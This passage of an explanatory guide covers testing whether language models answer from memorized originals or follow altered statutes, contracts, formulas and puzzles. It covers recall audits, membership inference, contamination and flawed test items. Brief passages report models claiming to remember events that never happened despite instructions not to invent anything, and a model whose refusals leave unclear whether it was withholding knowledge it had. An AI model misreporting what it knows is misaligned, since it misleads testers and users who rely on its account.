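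In one example, Alice is an apprentice who wants to enter an archive during an emergency rescue. The first rule forbids apprentices from entering, the second permits entry for an emergency rescue, and the second rule takes priority.

| Change | Solver's verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Permitted |
| Add an irrelevant fact | Permitted |
| Remove the emergency | Forbidden |
| Remove the priority | Unresolved conflict |

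The benchmark has 270 such worlds, each with four variants: one reorders the text, one changes a decisive fact, one changes a priority and one adds a distractor. The priority change is the one that alters a rule, and it doesn't make the text longer or more difficult.

With so few possible verdicts, a model can often be right by luck or for the wrong reason. Zhang trained a small model on verdicts alone. It got every verdict right but never rejected a wrong verdict with the correct explanation of the error. It might have learned to give such explanations if its training had included them, but the result shows that a model can score perfectly on verdicts without correctly explaining errors. A tester working with "permitted" and "forbidden" should also ask which rule decided the case, or choose provisions that produce a dollar amount.

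The benchmark is simpler than real law. Real statutes define words in distant sections, refer to other laws and use standards that people have to interpret, and Zhang says the benchmark is no substitute for legal expertise. More importantly for a recall test, the archive's rules are invented, like the corvane, so a model has no memory of a real law that conflicts with the text. A model could score perfectly here and still apply the real bankruptcy provision when given an altered version.

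OpenExempt is closer to real law. Servantez and colleagues encoded the bankruptcy exemptions of federal law and five states, and a solver finds the best way to assign a debtor's property to those exemptions. Language models drafted template sentences for describing the facts, and a legal professional screened them. But Servantez and colleagues had to leave out standards such as "reasonably necessary", remove or fill in references to outside laws, and drop provisions that their encoding couldn't express. They also vary the debtor's circumstances but not the rules, so a recall test would still need altered provisions. Even then, a good score would show only that a model follows changes to provisions whose results a program can calculate, which leaves out much legal work.

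### Presenting the variants to a model

The prompt should say that the supplied text governs. Otherwise, a model that answers an altered question from memory may have misunderstood what the tester wanted, since someone who asks what a bankrupt person may keep usually wants to know the actual law. The prompt in OpenExempt requires answers "based solely on applying the provided Federal and State statutes". The tester should use the same instruction with the original version and shouldn't mention that anything has changed, because the test is partly about whether the model notices.

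Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, measured how much such instructions matter. Five models read a false statement about a well-documented fact, such as who directed a film, and then answered a question about it. When told to rely only on the document, they followed the false statement nearly every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. With no instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, so the instruction to rely on the document may make little difference for simple facts. But when Claude had first given its own answer in the same conversation, it followed the statement only 85.1% of the time. Testers who also want to ask what the model remembers about the original should therefore use a separate conversation.

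Testers should normally turn web search off. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that models with search could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical benchmark. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. When a statute has been altered, search could instead lower scores by turning up the real statute. The model would then take the default answer from the search results rather than from memory. If the product under test always has search, the tester should save its queries and the pages it opens.

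Access to code is less of a problem. Experts who examined wrong answers for Gull and colleagues found that most were calculation slips. A Python interpreter could prevent these, so the remaining errors would better show whether the model followed the rule. In practice, Claude Sonnet 5 used an interpreter on 66% of problems and GPT-5.4 mini on 18%, but offering it changed neither model's accuracy by more than five points. The interpreter should have no network access, or the model could use it to search.

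Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before answering, can change scores considerably. GPT-5.4 mini gained 11.8 points when Gull and colleagues switched it from its default, which used no extended reasoning, to medium effort. If testers leave every model at its default, differences in scores may therefore reflect the settings rather than the models. Long reasoning can also use up the space allowed for the response, which left 99 of GLM-5.3's 2,250 responses empty. The model ranked seventh when empty responses counted as wrong, but first when only responses that stated an answer counted. Testers should report empty responses separately, because they aren't evidence of recall.

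Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Cheng and colleagues asked every question five times. Gull and colleagues asked each question once but used 15 variants of every template. Each model solved all 15 variants for between 31% and 90% of the templates. When Gull and colleagues repeated a set of questions three more times with four of the weaker models, overall accuracy barely changed. For a template that can generate many variants, new variants are therefore a better use of money than repeats. A handwritten rule change with only one version needs repeats because a single answer could be due to chance.

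Some templates should stay unpublished. Gull and colleagues generated their test questions from a secret random number and published a digital fingerprint of each question, so that others can confirm that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the results. This protects the particular numbers but not the method. Once a template is public, a developer can generate thousands of practice problems from it, and a model can learn the altered rule as thoroughly as the original. Cheng and colleagues therefore distinguish between holding back new questions drawn from a known template, which tests familiar calculations on new values, and holding back whole templates, which tests new calculations. Testing whether models follow unfamiliar rules requires holding back whole templates.

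## Checking whether the model knows the original

A lower score on variants is evidence of recall only if the model knows the original. Suppose a model gives the default answer of $1,550 for the altered car provision. Recall is a likely explanation if the model knows how the real exemption works. Otherwise, the tester should look for another explanation, such as unclear wording.

A *recall audit* tests whether a model knows the original by asking it, in a separate conversation, to reproduce the original or its answer without being shown the text. Testers can't assume that a model knows a text just because it is public. GPT-3, for example, knew the US Code imperfectly. The audit's result also affects how testers should interpret a good score on the variants.

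| Audit result | Model gives the default answer | Model follows the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the original | Probably recall | Set aside what it knew |
| Shows no knowledge of it | Probably something else | Followed the text, but may have had no habit to overcome |

The audit should test for the knowledge that produces the default answer. For the convertible note, that is the market custom of converting at the lower price. A model that fails to reproduce any particular note could still know this custom and be able to give the default answer.

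### Asking for the original

The most direct audit is to describe the original without revealing its content and ask the model to supply that content. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* for SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Each problem comes with data and the formulas that scientists have published to fit it, but the audit withheld both. It gave models only the quantity to predict and a list of input variables with their units and typical ranges, and asked them to write the standard formula as a short Python function.

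Each model tried to recall each formula five times, and GPT-4.1 compared every attempt with the published formula that fitted the data best. The constants could differ, but the variables, the exponents and the number of terms had to match. Huang and colleagues counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the five attempts matched. Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all fourteen models, 61 by only some of them and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, at 44.1%, and GPT-6 recalled 33.9%.

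Low figures like these could mean the audit was too strict. To check, Huang and colleagues ran it on AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook equations. Ten OpenAI models recalled 58.8% of those on average, compared with 28.3% of the SciLaws-Bench formulas. A tester auditing statutes or contracts can run the same check with a text the model almost certainly knows.

The audit can still miss formulas that a model is able to recall. Its prompt requested the most commonly cited formula if several existed, but the target was the one that fitted best, so a model that could recall both could fail by following instructions. Accepting other published formulas that also fitted well raised the recall rate by only 0.54 percentage points, but just 16 problems had more than one such formula. A model can also pass without remembering the formula if it can infer it from the variables, as when the inputs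 are mass and volume and the output is density.

### Where memory helped with altered laws

Huang and colleagues also built a simulator for each problem, governed by an altered version of a published law. For example, one law predicts how strongly an earthquake shakes the ground at a given distance, and the altered version adds a term for the energy that rock absorbs along the way. Models started with no data. They chose inputs, ran simulated experiments and used Python to work out the altered law.

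The table compares the formulas that every model recalled with those that none did. Its last two rows come from a separate task in which models tried to improve on the published formulas using real data. All figures are averages over the fourteen models.

| Result | 11 formulas recalled by all models | 46 formulas recalled by none |
|---|---|---|
| Altered law: recovered the published part | 92% | 61% |
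| Altered law: recovered all of it | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Real data: about equalled the best published formula | 49% | 16% |
| Real data: beat the best published formula | 12% | 36% |

Memory seems to have helped the models recover the unaltered part of the law, but not the new terms. The clearest case is the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. All fourteen models recovered the published formula, but none found the whole altered law. Memory may not explain the whole difference between 92% and 61%, though, because famous formulas tend to be simple, and simple formulas are easier to find from data.

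There is weak evidence that familiarity hindered the models. After recovering the published part of a famous law, models recovered the rest about one time in seven, compared with about one time in five for laws that no model had recalled. A model that recognizes a law may stop looking once the familiar formula fits reasonably well, but the new terms may also have been harder to detect in the famous laws. On real data, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and only matched it, but it beat the published formula for chiller efficiency with one of its own. Familiarity could explain this difference too, or the gravity formula may leave less room for improvement.

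Recalling more formulas doesn't explain which models did best. GPT-6 fully recovered 42% of the altered laws, while GPT-4o-mini fully recovered none. Among the altered laws based on formulas that no model had recalled, GPT-6 fully recovered 39%. It had recalled slightly fewer formulas than GPT-5.5 and considerably fewer than Claude Opus 5.5, yet it scored about 14 points higher than both on a 100-point scale of how much of each altered law a model recovered.

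These models had to discover the altered term by experiment, whereas a contract states it. A model that missed the term may have chosen its experiments badly, so the low rates of full recovery are weak evidence of how often a model would ignore a changed clause it could read.

### Asking for the answer with the source withheld

A model may know an outcome without being able to reproduce the text or formula behind it, so another audit method is to ask for the answer without supplying the source. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so later dates served as a control.

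| Average error | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| Daily close of the S&P 500 share index | 0.61% | 16.87% |

Recall of share prices from the decade before the cutoff was uneven, with an average error of 3.16% for the largest companies and 15.24% for the smallest. A tester should check each original separately, since a model that can recall one company's bonds or one state's exemptions may not recall another's.

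A model can answer accurately without remembering the answer. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the index's closing levels for the previous two days, GPT-4o's average error was only 0.64% even after the cutoff. The index seldom moves far in a day, so repeating a recent value gets close. The direction of the change was harder to guess. Given the same closing levels, GPT-4o got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it. An audit question needs an answer that the model can't easily work out or guess, which rules out most yes-or-no questions about a contract.

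Asking for supporting details makes lucky guesses easier to spot. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered questions about 1,300 past events that people had bet on. If a model claimed to remember an event, it had to give at least two details, which a grader checked using web search. One model correctly recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but dated the ceremony 22 September instead of 15 September. Models also sometimes claimed to remember outcomes that never happened, even though the prompt told them not to invent anything. A model's claim to know a provision is therefore weak evidence on its own.

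Models can also blend different versions of the same fact. Governments publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it later. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Claude Sonnet 3.5's recollections of US growth mixed the first estimates with the revised ones, whichever the researchers asked for. Statutes also change, so a model might remember an older limit of $4,000 for the car exemption. Its default answer for a $6,000 car would then be $2,000, and a tester who looks only for $1,550 would miss the recall. The tester should record what the model recalls in the audit and calculate a default answer from that as well.

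Crane and colleagues also measured less accurate recall than Lopez-Lira and colleagues had, and suspect that differences in the models or prompts were the cause. Auditing one model does not reliably show what another can recall.

### Instructions and disguises

Telling a model to forget the original may not stop it from using what it remembers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked about economic growth in each of the 51 quarters from 2011 to September 2023. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, the model answered for 50 quarters and was right 98% of the time about whether growth had exceeded 2.5%. When the question repeated the instruction, the model declined to answer for 38 quarters and was right for 9 of the other 13.

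The instruction changed the model's behaviour when it was part of the question. But the model had clearly learned the figures, and its refusals can't show whether it had stopped using them or was only withholding them. An answer of "I don't know" in a recall audit is ambiguous in the same way.

Disguising the original is also unreliable. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from chief executives' statements to investors. GPT-4o still identified the company every time for Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and 31% of the time for small companies. But it placed only 1.4% of the Microsoft statements in the right quarter, so it may have recognized the company without remembering the statement. A model could recognize a convertible note with invented terms in the same way. A tester can check by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which real instrument the note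 resembles.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue formally that once a model has seen the outcomes, its forecasts of them can't show how well it would have done without that knowledge. A correct forecast may come from memory, and the model may get a forecast wrong because it is acting as though it didn't know the outcome. Altered instruments largely avoid this problem, but the audit of whether the model knows the original does not. They point out that any such test sets only a lower limit on what a model knows, since a differently worded question might bring out more knowledge.

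### Completing a truncated text

For a famous text, the tester can supply the opening words and compare the model's continuation with the real one. The federal car exemption begins "The debtor's interest, not to exceed", and a model that continues with "$4,450 in value, in one motor vehicle" was almost certainly trained on it.

Legal drafting is so repetitive that a model can often predict the next few words of a clause it has never seen. A completion test should therefore cut the text off just before something hard to guess, such as an amount or an unusual exception. Including some invented provisions in the same style, cut off in the same way, helps show how often the model matches the text by chance.

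This audit detects memorized wording, so it misses a model that has learned the rule but not its exact wording. A chat model may also summarize the rest of the text or decline to reproduce it, even if it has memorized it. Other models may recite a section perfectly but be unable to apply it, so an error on the variant may not come from recalling the original rule.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means using a model's probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, and these probabilities should be higher for text it was trained on. The simplest method averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the text. A method called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, such as exact prices and dates, and a refinement of it adjusts for how predictable each position is. Other methods compare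 the model's log-probability for the text with how well the text compresses, or with a reference model's log-probability.

*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tried all five methods on seven small models with different training cutoffs, using 42,800 prompts about the shares of 50 large American companies. The first version, from March 2026, reported that filtering out apparently memorized predictions improved a trading strategy. Roy and colleagues later withdrew that claim after finding several errors, such as charging trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

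Roy and colleagues' revised analysis is more useful to a tester. For each prompt, they tested whether the scores could identify which models had been trained on data from the prompt's date. The measure was how often a model trained on that date's data ranked above one that wasn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best methods scored 0.99. But newer and larger models predict nearly all text better, and they also have later cutoffs. When they adjusted for how well each model usually predicts text, the results fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, because the methods had been telling the models apart rather than detecting what they were trained on.

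Comparing dates within a single model didn't solve the problem. TinyLlama seemed to be an exception, scoring 0.93 across all dates, but its score was only 0.38, worse than chance, for prompts within three months of the cutoff. A real memory signal should have remained there, because prompts from just before and just after the cutoff differ in little except whether the model could have trained on them. Roy and colleagues conclude that the method had picked up gradual changes over time.

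Another of their scores separated the two groups perfectly, but only because it included the time between each prompt's date and the model's cutoff, which they had also used to define which prompts were in the training period.

Despite these results, membership inference might still work for a statute that appears thousands of times in training data. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were template sentences that may never have appeared in any training data, even when their dates came before the cutoff. But the main methods need the probability of every token in the supplied text, and Roy and colleagues note that commercial providers don't expose these probabilities. Even a correct result would show only that the text was in the training data, and a model can forget or misremember what it was trained on.

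### Connecting recall to performance

A model may know an original without using that knowledge. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a regression to check whether a model used what it knew. *Lookahead bias* is the use of information from after a forecast's supposed date. If memory contributes to a model's forecasts, they should be more accurate when the model remembers what happened.

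Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's share price. In a separate query, they gave it only the company's name and the next trading day's date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured recall as the probability the model assigned to "up" plus the probability it assigned to "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan had sent the shares soaring, the probability of "up" alone was about 0.9999.

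They then estimated how the next day's return, in percent, depended on the forecast and on recall:

*return* = *a* + 0.141 × *forecast* + *b* × *recall* + 0.162 × (*forecast* × *recall*)

Here *a* allows for differences between companies and dates, and *b* for any direct link between recall and returns. If the forecasts did not draw on memory, the coefficient on the last term should be about zero. When recall is 0, a forecast one step higher goes with a return 0.141 percentage points higher. When recall is 1, the difference is 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 percentage points, more than twice as much. Gao and colleagues found a weaker but still statistically significant effect when the model used transcripts of company calls to predict investment spending.

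The regression can detect whether memory contributes to the forecasts but, as Gao and colleagues say, it can't measure how much. In 2024, after the model's training data ended, its forecasts from news headlines still predicted returns, with a coefficient of 0.436. The recall term was no longer significant that year, which Gao and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But recall was so close to zero for every company in 2024 that the regression had almost no variation in recall from which to estimate an effect.

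News coverage could also explain the earlier result. Large price movements attract more coverage, so a model is more likely to remember them. A correct judgment about a headline also goes with a larger return on days when prices move a lot. The forecasts could therefore look more powerful on well-remembered days even if the model judged every headline on its content.

The same idea works for altered instruments. Suppose a tester audits 100 provisions and finds that the model knows half of them. Accuracy falls from 95% on the originals to 70% on the variants for the provisions it knows, and from 85% to 80% for the rest. The drop is 20 points larger where the model knew the original, which is much better evidence of recall than the average drop of 15 points. As with the share prices, the provisions a model knows may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. The comparison is more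 convincing if the unfamiliar provisions are matched controls with the same kind of alteration.

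## Design faults that can pass for recall or for reasoning

A drop in accuracy on altered items can come from how the tester built them rather than from the model recalling the originals. A test can also fail to detect recall when it occurs.

### Variants that are harder than the originals

A model may do worse on the altered car provision than on the real one because it is recalling the real rule, or because the altered, all-or-nothing rule is harder to apply. Even variants from a single template can differ in difficulty, and *LPDS* (2026) uses this to scale the difficulty of a problem while keeping its logic fixed.

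A *matched control* helps to separate the two explanations. The tester invents a provision that the model can't have seen, such as one from a made-up country that protects up to 3,900 crowns of a weaver's loom, and checks that it is as hard as the real one. The tester then alters it in the same way. Suppose many such pairs give these scores:

| Provisions | Before the change | After the change | Drop |
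|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Unfamiliar | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 2 points | 8 points |

The change cost 7 points even where the model had nothing to remember, so only 8 of the 15 points reflect familiarity.

This subtraction is valid only if the change makes both sets harder by the same amount and the model has no habit that carries over to the invented provisions. The second condition is doubtful for the loom. Real exemptions often protect property up to a limit, so a model may apply a limit there too. Some of the 7 points would then also come from recall, and the estimate of 8 would be too low.

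Scores near 0% or 100% cause a different problem, because drops of the same size may not be equivalent. A fall from 99% to 94% multiplies the errors by six, while a fall from 60% to 55% increases them by an eighth. At the other end, a change may be so difficult that the model gets everything wrong, and accuracy falls from 95% to 0% on familiar provisions and from 85% to 0% on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who compares the drops would attribute the 10-point difference to familiarity, even though the familiar provisions simply started 10 points higher.

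A model that is already guessing has no accuracy to lose when a question is altered, which is easy to overlook. In *Caliper* (2026), five models lost an average of 7.6 points when the researchers reworded questions about the effects of an intervention. Rewording questions about what someone would merely observe made no difference, and the paper concludes that general difficulty can't explain the 7.6-point drop. But models such as Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50% on the observational questions with either wording. These are yes-or-no questions, so the models may have been guessing.

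People can help establish that two sets of items are equally hard. In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) used *xiehouyu*, Chinese riddles that often depend on a pun. "Confucius moves house" means "always losing", because he would have nothing but books to carry, and "books" sounds like "lose" in Chinese. Hu and colleagues compared rare punning riddles from a dictionary with 243 that linguists had just written. Each question had four answer choices.

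| | Rare existing riddles | New riddles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 points |
| Six leading Chinese models, average | 90.6% | 67.0% | 23.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% | 1.2 points |

The two sets were about equally hard for people, so the Chinese models' large gap is good evidence that they had memorized many of the rare riddles. Claude's small gap supports this, since anything that made the new riddles harder for language models in general should have lowered Claude's score too.

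Published exam results can serve the same purpose at no cost. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that people did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, while models did worse, possibly because they had seen the older problems in training.

Matching items after a dataset is built can mean discarding most of it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared reasoning questions with factual ones and found that prompt length alone was enough to predict the type. Pairing questions of nearly equal length then left only 20 usable examples. Writing a control alongside each variant will probably waste fewer items.

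Strict scoring can also make variants look harder. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turns each problem into several variants, and its strict score gives credit only for solving all of them. A model with a 90% chance of solving each of five variants will solve all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so it seems to lose 31 points even if it recalled nothing. *VAR-MATH* therefore adds a looser score that gives partial credit. On that score, SRPO-Qwen-32B lost 4.6% on the 2025 AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 21.2%.

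### The dispute over altered alphabets

One letter-string problem is to change *ijkl* in the same way that *abcd* changes to *abce*. Most people answer *ijkm*. Webb and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 outperformed university students on most types of letter-string problem, but critics suspected that the model relied on the familiar order of the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried non-standard versions and also gave them to people to confirm that the problems were valid.

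Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the alphabet with symbols. They printed the new order at the top of each problem. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the GPT models did much worse. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75.4% and GPT-4 45.2%. The hardest problems could not be used to measure a drop, because people averaged only 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, with little change from one alphabet to another.

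Webb and colleagues replied to an early version of this work, arguing that the obstacle was counting. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in a list, which language models of the time did badly. When GPT-4 could run code, it used code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. It scored almost the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had not simply learned the published problems. It still got 9 out of 10 problems of one type wrong, and on those it hadn't used code to measure the distance between letters.

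Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length first. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than from a better ability to count.

Difficulty with counting is also a weaker explanation for errors on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems than for errors on Hodel and West's, which used steps of two letters. A problem like *ijkl* requires no counting beyond finding the next letter. Lewis and Mitchell had asked the models to name the letter just before or after a given one in each altered alphabet, and the models were usually right.

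Lewis and Mitchell also changed a puzzle without adding any counting. The solver has to fill in the empty cell of a three-by-three grid of digits. When they moved the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people scored 71.5% on the usual grids and 77.1% on the altered ones. When asked where the empty cell was, GPT-4 answered correctly in all nine trials. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected its accuracy, so the unusual layout seems to have been the problem.

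Together, the experiments suggest that counting explains part of the models' trouble with altered alphabets but not their general sensitivity to unfamiliar formats. They are weak evidence about current models, because Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT models from 2023 or earlier and did not let them reason step by step. A tester can avoid much of this dispute by giving the model a code interpreter for both originals and variants, and by testing the supporting skill, in this case counting, separately.

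### Questions with two right answers, or none

Letter-string problems can also have more than one defensible answer. Suppose a problem uses a shuffled alphabet in which *x y l k w* is the correct order, and its example changes *x k l y w* to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth gives the same result. For *h r q a j*, sorting gives *j r q a h* and swapping gives *h a q r j*. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors by GPT-4 with code followed a valid alternative rule of this kind.

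Altered legal texts can have the same fault. If the new provision protects a car "worth $4,450 or less", it is unclear whether a $6,000 car with a $2,000 loan secured on it qualifies. A model that subtracts the loan will treat the car as protected. An ambiguity like this tends to produce many identical wrong answers that don't match the default answer, often from strong models. The remedy is to have two people solve each item without seeing the answer key, then rewrite any item on which they disagree. Nwadike and colleagues note that correcting ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in existing benchmarks can even change the ranking of models.

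The best-known unsolvable items come from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave models puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. In their river-crossing puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

They used a boat for three for all the larger puzzles. As Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, explain, the puzzle has a solution only if

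*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1.

With *k* = 3, the puzzle can be solved only with five or fewer pairs, so every model was bound to fail the versions with six or more.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can escort the others across one pair at a time, so the 100-pair puzzle needs 197 crossings but very little planning.

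In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding still held, because most of the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. That is a fair reply for the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with the puzzles that used a two-person boat, so the failure wasn't common to all reasoning models.

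The river crossing puzzle matters for tests of recall because Shojaee and colleagues suggested that training data partly explained models' failures on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, but failed the 11-move river crossing. The researchers thought larger river crossings might be rare on the web, so that models had seen few examples. The 11-move crossing can be solved, but failures on the impossible crossings would have fitted the same explanation just as well.

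Answer length alone doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi failures, although critics also argued that models failed the largest puzzles because the answers were too long to write out. *N* disks take at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at about eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues found that models typically made their first mistake on the eight-disk puzzle at around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space.

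If every model's score suddenly drops to zero at the same problem size, the items may be impossible to solve. A tester can check this beforehand by running a solver on each item.

### Unclear instructions and missing answers

A model may misread even a prompt that says the supplied text governs, and control items can reveal the misreading. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), researchers showed two Claude models pictures of optical illusions, with a false statement about which side was slightly larger, and asked which side looked larger. The models mostly chose the side that the illusion favours, contradicting the statement.

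The researchers also used the same wording with control pictures, where the statement named a side at random. Sonnet chose the other side only 16% of the time, so it normally followed the statement, and the illusion had overridden it. Without extended reasoning, Haiku chose the other side 69% of the time, apparently because it treated the words "even so" in the prompt as signalling a contrast. Its answers on the illusions are therefore weak evidence of whether it was ignoring the statement.

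A tester can put the same instruction above an invented provision that has no real counterpart. If the model ignores that provision too, the wording of the instruction needs fixing.

Refusals can inflate the familiarity gap too. Suppose a model scores 95% on the originals, then answers 80 of 100 variants correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines to answer 12. Its score on the variants is 80% if refusals count as errors, a gap of 15 points, but 91% if only the answered questions count, a gap of 4 points. The second method may understate the gap, because a model may decline the questions it finds hardest, so the tester should report refusals separately and give both figures.

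Automatic graders need to recognise refusals before they can do this. The grader in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) detects refusal language and treats it as a separate kind of failure. *Medmarks* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which models chose the right option but lost the mark because of how they wrote it. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer. The revised grader accepts the option's letter, its exact text or both.

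When GPT-4 responded that a pattern was too uncertain to answer, Webb and colleagues reran the question until it produced an answer. This keeps refusals out of the error count, but it also discards a reasonable response to an ambiguous item.

### Training on the same templates

A test can miss recall if the model has been trained on similar variants. Suppose a developer has trained a model on thousands of examples of the all-or-nothing car provision. The model may score 95% on the original and 94% on the variant, and the small gap will look like careful reading. A new change, such as protecting only cars worth *more* than $4,450, might lower its score to 75%.

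Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested how far practice like this can raise scores. They trained the open model Olmo 3 on *semantic duplicates* of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half of MuSR, but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. The model had learned something that worked on new questions, but only on those of the same kind.

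That last result is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 was already near chance on the detective puzzles, scoring 28% when guessing would score 24%. Still, training on material that only resembled the MuSR questions barely changed accuracy, so familiarity with the topic doesn't explain the gain.

Even light contamination can raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of benchmark questions, and training at that rate raised accuracy on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points. By comparison, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average gain of 10.8 points from training on three full copies of six benchmarks.

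Filtering the training data is unlikely to solve this. None of the standard methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. A tester who has kept some templates private can compare a model's scores on a public template with its scores on an equally difficult private one. If the public scores are much higher, the model has probably practised on that template.

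### Answer options that give the answer away

A high score on invented material, which is meant to rule out recall, does not necessarily show that a model understood anything. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025), a physician made up an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded the physician's notes into textbooks and wrote 488 four-option questions about them. The tested models averaged 63.8% without reading the textbooks, while two physicians who each tried 100 of the questions scored 27%, about what guessing would give.

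Griot and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 only the answer options, without the questions. It chose correctly 46.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% when the questions were included. The correct options couldn't be identified by their length, but other exam tricks, such as choosing the most specific option, appeared in its reasoning. The model also applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the fictional ones, which sometimes led to the correct answer.

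The physicians did much worse than the models, even though they could have used the same tricks. One possibility is that language models wrote the options, and other models can detect patterns in machine-written wrong answers that people miss. Griot and colleagues accept that some bias of this sort may remain but doubt that it explains the whole difference, partly because the physicians scored so low. But the physicians' low scores don't rule out this explanation if only models notice the patterns.

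Real exam questions have the same weakness. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) found that some models scored above 50% on standard medical benchmarks with the question hidden. They also asked the questions without options and, separately, with the correct option replaced by "None of the provided options". *From Small to Large* (2026) also tests medical questions with and without options.

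Free-text answers usually need a second model to judge them, and judges make mistakes. When Cocchieri and colleagues had a medical expert review 200 difficult cases, the expert fully agreed with the judge on about 81%. Many questions about contracts and tax rules have a dollar amount as the answer, which a program can check instead.

If a test has to be multiple choice, the tester can run it once without the altered contract or statute. A model that still picks the right answer much more often than chance didn't need the text. A model that knows the real law should choose the default answer instead, so this run is also a rough check of recall.

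### Variants that are already familiar

Some changes replace one well-known rule with another, as the spring template does. For example, pre-money and post-money caps on a convertible note are both standard, so a model may handle a switch from one to the other by recalling the usual method for the new cap.

The new Chinese riddles have a milder version of this fault. Hu and colleagues had the linguists base most of them on existing riddles and reuse the same puns. In one old riddle, a nephew lights the way for his uncle with a lantern, and the pun depends on "uncle" sounding like "old". In the new one, the nephew guards his uncle with a shield, and "guarding the uncle" sounds like "guarding the old", which means being conservative. A model that has memorized the old riddle already has the pun for the new one. The Chinese models' 23.6-point gap may therefore underestimate how much they relied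 on memory.

To check whether an altered rule matches a real one, a tester can describe the rule to the model in a separate conversation and ask which contracts or statutes work that way. If the model names a genuine example, the tester needs to make a less common change.

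## Measuring the gap and reading the errors

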